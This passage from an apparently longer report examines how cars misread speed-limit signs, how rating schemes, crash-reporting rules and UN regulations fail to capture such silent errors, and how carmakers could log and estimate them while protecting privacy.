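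Asking drivers questions might work better than telling them to look ahead, since drivers who expected questions in the Federal Highway Administration's road test looked at more signs. A car could occasionally ask the driver what the speed limit is before showing it. Researchers at North Carolina State University have tested spoken prompts about driving in partially automated cars, but not this question. One of the researchers, Xiaolu Bai, reports in NC State's *How simple prompts can make partially automated cars safer* (2025) that the prompts were not enough when drivers were absorbed in a demanding task.

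### Capping the credit for assistance

*Addressing Driver Disengagement and Proper System Use* recommends designing partial automation with driver monitoring, reminders that escalate through several senses, and countermeasures for drivers who do not respond. IIHS's *Partial Driving Automation Safeguards* (2024) is a rating based on similar ideas. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that in the first results, no system did well in every category, but each category had at least one system that did.

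Euro NCAP goes further and makes the credit for assistance depend on how well the car keeps the driver engaged. Testers score vehicle assistance (V) and driver engagement (E) out of 100 each, and the car receives only the lower of the two:

C = min(V, E).

They add C to a score out of 100 for safety backup, which covers blocked sensors, sleeping drivers and collision avoidance. A car that scores 90 for assistance, 60 for engagement and 75 for backup would total 165 points without the cap and be graded "very good". With the cap, C is 60, the total is 135 and the grade is "moderate". Better steering or sign reading would not raise the grade until the manufacturer also improved engagement. Euro NCAP has a related rule for its star rating. To prevent over-reliance, a car that offers partial automation gets no points for driver monitoring unless it reaches half marks in both the monitoring and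 the steering cooperation parts of the engagement score.

The cap gives manufacturers a good reason to invest in engagement, but none of the 100 engagement points depends on whether drivers notice a wrong speed limit. The points cover the information given to buyers, the symbols that show what is switched on, driver monitoring, and how easily the driver can steer against the system. The cap applies only to partial automation, so it does not affect a car with a speed limit display and limit-linked cruise control but no steering assistance.

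A wrong speed limit can also weaken driver monitoring. When partial automation is on, Euro NCAP lets manufacturers delay the warning drivers get for looking away from the road too long, for instance from 3 to 4.5 seconds. The timing must depend on the situation, such as whether pedestrians are present or the cruise control is set above the speed limit. But the car can compare the set speed only with the limit it has identified. If it displays 50 in a 30 zone and the driver sets the cruise control to 50, the set speed will not trigger an earlier warning.

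### Names, training and practice with failures

Euro NCAP bases ten of the 100 engagement points on the system's name. It gives all ten to a name with a form of "assist", and five to a name with neither "assist" nor a word that implies automation. It rejects terms such as "auto", "pilot" and "self-drive", and checks advertisements for claims or pictures that suggest the car needs no supervision, such as a picture of a driver with no hands on the wheel.

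The effect of a system's name on driver behaviour is hard to isolate. In IIHS's survey, Super Cruise users were the most likely to feel comfortable not watching the road, although its name contains neither "auto" nor "pilot". Users of ProPILOT Assist, which has both "pilot" and "assist" in its name, were the least likely. Hands-free driving, which only Super Cruise allowed, probably matters more than the name. Intelligent speed assistance already has "assistance" in its name, so a better name can do little to reduce over-reliance on its sign reading.

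Training has a mixed record. The 14 people in the month-long Autopilot study had half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road, but they still learned how long they could ignore the wheel. In the Boston study, training that stressed the benefits of Pilot Assist may have encouraged drivers to do other things while driving. These studies did not test training on the specific situations where sign recognition is weak, such as motorway exits, roadworks and supplementary plates. Drivers would need that kind of training to know which signs to check themselves.

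Practice with real failures looks more promising. Drivers in Louw and colleagues' simulator soon reacted faster, though they had known that failures would come. Practice with sign recognition would not need the staged failures that Bainbridge opposed. If a car gets one in ten speed-limit changes wrong, a half-hour drive with ten changes will include one error on average, which an instructor who knows the route could point out.

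No known trial has tested such a drive. Its effect on habits would also have to last longer than new users' natural caution, which seemed to wear off within weeks in two of the Boston groups.

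## Recording errors that nobody noticed

An instructor can point out a wrong speed limit on a half-hour drive along a known route, but in everyday driving nobody checks the car's limits against the true ones. A driver who doesn't notice a wrong limit doesn't complain or correct the car, and usually doesn't crash, so nothing prompts the car to save a record.

Engineers usually have a car save data in response to a trigger, such as a crash, a fault or a driver overriding the system. For sign reading, these triggers miss most errors and capture an unrepresentative sample of the rest. In the earlier invented example, car Y's driver noticed 18 limits that were too low and 8 that were too high. A log that depended on the driver noticing would hold 26 entries, 69% of them for limits that were too low, although 80% of the car's errors were limits that were too high.

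### What cars and carmakers record now

None of the main recording and reporting schemes would identify a misread sign that did not lead to a crash.

| Record | What triggers an entry | Would a misread sign without a crash appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | A crash | No |
| NHTSA's crash reporting order | A crash with automation on, usually a serious one | No |
| UN Regulation No 171, incident reports | A collision with an injury or an airbag deployment | No |
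| UN Regulation No 171, yearly reports | None, since the totals cover all driving | Only as part of a percentage |
| EU figures on the use of ISA | None, since the totals cover all driving | Only as part of a percentage |

An event data recorder stores readings such as speed and braking from the moments around a crash. The UN rules for recorders in cars and vans, published on EUR-Lex, do not cover the car's identification number, its location, the date and time, or driver information. The missing location matters little after a crash, because the police know where the car is. If the recorder also kept the speed limit the car displayed, the police could compare it with the sign.

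The experts who revise these rules have been considering other additions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulations, a 2026 proposal would have recorders keep distraction warnings from the 240 seconds before a collision and drowsiness warnings from the 600 seconds before it. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 3.3 km in 240 seconds, so a record of displayed limits over the same period would often include the moment when the camera misread the sign.

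In the United States, carmakers report crashes under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. They must report a crash if partial automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected road user. They have five days after learning of the crash to report it. For self-driving cars, the order also covers many crashes that only damage property.

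The order does not cover assistance that controls only speed. If a car with limit-linked cruise control holds 48 in a 30 zone and kills a pedestrian, the manufacturer need not report the crash under this order, whatever speed limit the panel showed. If the car was also steering, the manufacturer must report it.

Some respondents to a consultation wanted the order to cover more, but NHTSA decided to keep it unchanged in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (May 2026). The agency declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. It expects about 3,700 reports a year of crashes involving partial automation, each taking about two hours to prepare.

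Reporting every wrong speed limit in the same way would take too long. Suppose 100,000 cars each pass 20 changes of limit a day and get one in ten wrong. They would make 200,000 errors a day, and at two hours per report, one day's errors would take 400,000 hours to report. NHTSA estimates that complying with the whole order now takes companies 19,208 hours a year. Cars would instead have to log silent errors automatically, and carmakers would have to report totals or samples.

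NHTSA also plans to make the order a permanent regulation. The law firm Honigman's *NHTSA To Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* quotes the agency as saying it may expand the range of reportable incidents and require companies to report how far their cars travel.

UN Regulation No 171 sets approval rules for partial automation in the countries that apply it. The original version, published on EUR-Lex, requires carmakers to monitor "safety-critical occurrences" and report them to the approval authority as soon as practical. These are collisions in which someone is injured and needs medical help, or in which airbags or similar devices go off. A collision counts only if the system was on at the time or in the five seconds before.

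Carmakers must also report at least once a year on ordinary driving. The report includes the distance driven and how often the system switched itself off, for instance because it detected a fault. It also includes the percentage of that distance for which the driver had set a speed above the limit the system had determined.

Sign-reading errors can make this percentage misleading, because displaying too high a limit, the more dangerous error, improves the figure. Suppose drivers cover 100 km in 30 km/h zones with the speed set to 50 km/h. If the car reads every sign correctly, all 100 km count as above the limit, but if it displays 50 throughout, none do.

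The UN adopted a new version of the regulation in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). It includes provisions on speed limit assistance and on the data in the periodic reports. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) records that during the negotiations, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that earlier versions had been safe enough, and Norway's representative asked a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that each new version added uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies.

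For ISA, the European Commission required carmakers to report how much of the time or distance drivers had the system on, and how much they observed or overrode the limit it perceived. Approval authorities had to pass on combined figures at least every six months for two years from July 2024. These figures have the same flaw as the percentage under the UN regulation, since a driver doing 45 in a 30 zone counts as observing the limit if the car displays 50.

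The Commission's rules also bar an ISA system from continuously recording data about specific incidents of speeding, or keeping or transmitting such data, unless the system needs the data to work or other approval rules require it. A carmaker could probably still log disagreements between the camera and the map, because a disagreement is not an incident of speeding. But an entry that included the car's speed might well count as data about one.

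### Triggers that could catch a silent error

The simplest trigger for a log entry is a disagreement between the camera and the map, because the car already has both values. Van der Laan and colleagues describe the two as complementary inputs, so a conflict suggests that at least one is wrong. Engineers can make the trigger much more sensitive for a log than for a driver alert, because a false entry only takes up storage and a reviewer's time. The car should also log each case where the map contains a new limit and the camera finds no sign, since the camera may have missed one. The trigger fails when the camera and the map agree on the wrong limit.

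A driver's correction is another useful trigger. If a car with limit-linked cruise control changes to 50 and the driver immediately turns it down to 30, the displayed limit may be wrong. Few drivers may do this, but an error at a fixed place gives many drivers the chance. Suppose each driver has a 10% chance of noticing the error and correcting the speed. The chance that at least one of 50 drivers does so is

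1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%.

A few attentive drivers could therefore reveal an error that the other 45 or so never noticed. The calculation assumes that the drivers notice the error independently. If a hedge hides the sign, perhaps none of them will. Drivers also change their speed for other reasons, such as traffic or impatience, so a reviewer should look for many similar corrections at one place.

Carmakers can also compare readings from different cars. If 97 cars read a sign as 30 and three read it as 80, the three are probably wrong. If every car starts reading 30 where the map has 50, the authority has probably changed the limit. The European Commission already allows cars to use information about temporary signs that other vehicles share in real time. But cars with the same software can all make the same error, so comparing different manufacturers' cars would reveal more than comparing cars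 of one model.

Such a comparison may take days, and by then the cars may have deleted their images of the sign. The carmaker could instead have the next few cars that pass the place each save an image. This wouldn't work for the sticker on the bus in Prague, because the bus would be gone when the next car passed.

All of these triggers respond only to possible errors, so carmakers can't use them to measure how often the system is wrong overall. To measure that, they need people to review a random sample of stored images and compare the true limit with the displayed one. If reviewers checked 1,000 randomly chosen changes of limit and found 97 errors, the error rate would be 9.7%, give or take about 1.8 percentage points. Euro NCAP's testers establish the true limit in a similar way on their logged drives, but a carmaker could sample from everywhere its customers drive.

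If the sample includes only images saved when a car recognises a sign, reviewers will never see the signs it missed. The car should therefore also save some images at random places, and at places where a map or another car has recorded a sign. Random review is inefficient for finding particular errors, because at an error rate of 1% reviewers would look at about 100 changes for each error they found. Carmakers would still need the other triggers to decide what to repair.

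### What a log entry should contain

The following entry is invented, but it describes an error like the one with the bus in Prague.

| Field | Example | What it helps a reviewer work out |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 16:42:10 | Whether a limit for certain hours applied, and where the sun was |
| Place | Position, direction and lane | Which signs the car passed, and whether other cars made an error there |
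| Image | Two frames showing a bus at a stop | What the software took for a sign |
| Camera reading | 100 | Whether the software misread the number or missed the sign |
| Map value | 50 | Whether the map was out of date |
| Displayed limit | 100 | Which source the car used |
| Confidence | 0.97 | Whether a display of uncertainty could have helped |
| Speed | 46 km/h | Whether the error caused or suppressed a warning |
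| Driver action | None within 60 seconds | Whether the driver may have noticed |
| Software and map version | 8.2 and 2026-1 | Whether an update fixed the error |

The camera reading, the map value and the displayed limit need separate fields in the log. Suppose two cars both display 50 in a 30 zone. In one, the camera read 30, but the map value was 50 and the software chose the map. In the other, the camera missed the sign and the software used the same map value. These errors would look identical in a log that recorded only the displayed limit, but an engineer would have to fix the first by changing the rule for choosing between sources and the second by improving sign detection.

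The entry has no field for the true limit, because the car doesn't have that information. A reviewer has to add it from the image or from the road authority's records. The 60-second wait allows for drivers who need time to realise that the displayed limit is wrong. An entry with no driver action doesn't prove that the driver missed the error, since the driver may have noticed it and ignored the panel.

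Storing the versions is easy. The European Commission already requires the version of any map data that ISA uses to be easy to check. Without the versions, an engineer could not tell whether a fall in errors followed an update or a change in the weather.

### Estimating the errors that every check missed

Even several triggers together will miss some errors, but engineers can estimate how many by comparing the errors that two checks find. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, release them and see what share of a second catch is marked.

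Suppose that camera-map disagreement reveals 60 errors over some period and drivers' corrections reveal 50, with 20 errors appearing on both lists. Reviewers have confirmed all of them. The camera-map check found 20 of the 50 errors that drivers corrected, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all errors, the total is

60 / 0.40 = 150.

In general, if one check finds n₁ errors, the other finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

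N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 60 × 50 / 20 = 150.

The two checks found 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 different errors, so they both missed about 60 of the estimated 150. The estimate is imprecise because only 20 errors turned up in both checks, and a total from about 110 to 185 is reasonably compatible with these numbers.

The formula assumes that an error's chance of appearing on one list doesn't depend on whether it is on the other. This assumption fails when both checks tend to miss the same errors. Suppose there are another 100 errors that neither check can find, for instance because a hedge hides the sign from both camera and driver and the map still has the old limit. The two lists would still contain 60 and 50 errors, with 20 in common, so the estimate would still be 150. But the true total would be 250, and both checks would have missed 160 of those errors.

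The estimate can be far too low even if every error can be found. If there are 100 easy errors, of which each check finds half, and 200 hard ones, of which each check finds 5%, then each check finds 50 + 10 = 60 errors. On average, 25 easy errors and 0.5 hard ones appear on both lists. The estimate is then 60 × 60 / 25.5 ≈ 141, less than half of the true 300. The lists overlap heavily because both consist mostly of easy errors, and this makes the checks look more thorough than they are.

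The estimate can also be too high. If the two checks record slightly different positions and reviewers fail to match five of the 20 shared errors, the estimate rises from 150 to 60 × 50 / 15 = 200. It also rises if the checks tend to find different errors, for example if one is better at finding missed signs and the other at finding stickers on lorries.

Camera-map disagreement and drivers' corrections probably miss so many of the same errors that the estimate is too low. It would be better to pair one of them with a source that fails for different reasons, such as a road authority's list of its own signs. Pairing one of them with a random sample of reviewed images would be better still, because an error's chance of being sampled doesn't depend on how hard it is to find. Reviewers could still overlook an error if the image did not show the sign.

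### Missing crashes and blacked-out reports

Crashes are much easier to detect than wrong speed limits, but even crash records have gaps. In NHTSA's inquiry into FSD in poor visibility, Tesla said limitations in its data and labelling kept it from uniformly identifying all crashes that happened with the system on. Jalopnik quotes the agency's concern that this "could have led to under-reporting", and adds that NHTSA is separately investigating long delays in Tesla's crash reports. A company that has trouble identifying its own crashes would have far more trouble with wrong limits, which don't set off an airbag or prompt an insurance claim.

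Differences in logging also make manufacturers hard to compare. According to a late 2024 Engadget article, *Trump's team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*, Tesla had reported more than 1,500 crashes and accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal ones. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that Tesla had more cars with such systems on the road and collected more real-time crash data than other companies, which could inflate its share.

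The same problem would arise with wrong speed limits. If one carmaker logs 90 of 100 errors and another logs 50 of 500, the first will look almost twice as bad, although its cars made a fifth as many errors. A regulator that punished companies for the number of entries would therefore discourage good logging. NHTSA says its order isn't designed for comparing technologies, and it declined to collect total mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

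Outsiders see even less than the regulator does. Under the order, a carmaker may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Consumer Reports objects in *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026) that these can be critical details, and that the written account can help researchers and the public understand how a crash happened. It had already complained in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the current version of the order does little about under-reporting.

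NHTSA replied that federal law prevents it from releasing confidential business information, but that it will keep reviewing whether it can publish more. It also declined to require independent verification of the reports, saying that this would delay them and that it does not rely entirely on what companies report.

The dispute has practical consequences. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in October 2025, in Florida and Arizona, in which other vehicles hit Teslas that had stopped in live motorway lanes. Both Tesla drivers died. Tesla's reports confirmed that driver assistance had been on, but the company had blacked out all three items in both reports. Popa adds that RDW, the Dutch authority that approved FSD, sealed its own safety review at Tesla's request.

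In August 2026, a Tesla crossed the central reservation of a road in Vineland, New Jersey, and killed the driver of an oncoming car. Police described it as a driver losing control, and news reports didn't mention driver assistance. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, matched the crash to a report that was redacted but still showed that Tesla had marked its driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged". That does not show that the system caused the crash, and under the 30-second rule the driver could have switched it off before the crash.

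A misread sign would be harder to trace in this way. NHTSA suggests that companies put other relevant details in the written account, so a carmaker that mentioned a wrong displayed limit would probably do so there. It could then ask NHTSA to keep that passage confidential. Carmakers have a reasonable case for protecting details of how their software works, but a much weaker one for protecting the displayed limit, which anyone in the driver's seat could have seen.

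### Privacy, and what a log can do for the driver

A log of times, places and speeds also records where someone went and how often they were speeding. Removing the driver's name may not make the log anonymous, because a car that parks outside the same house every night is easy to link to a person. Since the driver is responsible for speeding even when the display is wrong, an entry meant to document the car's error could be used as evidence against the driver.

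Carmakers can reduce these risks by keeping entries only for suspected errors and the random sample, blurring faces and number plates, and deleting the car's identity before anyone reviews an entry. The car could store only whether the driver slowed down, instead of the exact speed. Carmakers could also publish totals for each sign, for example that 40 of 100 cars displayed 50 there.

Each of these measures removes information that a reviewer might need. Without any link between entries, 40 errors from one car with a badly aimed camera look the same as one error from each of 40 cars. If the car rounds the time to the nearest day, a reviewer can't tell whether the sun was low. Asking drivers for permission may bias the log, because drivers who often speed have more reason to refuse.

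A more basic objection is that a log doesn't help the driver when the error happens. A driver who passes a school at 45 because the panel shows 50 gets no benefit from an entry that someone reads next month, so logging can't replace reading signs. It can help later drivers, however, if it leads the carmaker to correct the error sooner. Suppose 200 cars with the same error pass a sign every day. If the carmaker takes 40 days to find and correct the error, the cars will display the wrong limit 8,000 times. If the error remains until a yearly map update, they will display it up to 73,000 times.

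The carmaker could help sooner by sending cars a list of places with suspected errors. At those places, the panel could show a question mark until someone had confirmed the true limit, giving drivers a warning that the car's own software could not produce. The list would help with a badly placed sign or an outdated map, but not with stickers on moving buses.

A log could also correct a driver's idea of how reliable sign recognition is. A monthly message could list the places where the car had probably shown a wrong limit, including errors the driver never noticed. No known trial has tested whether such a list would get drivers to start reading signs again.
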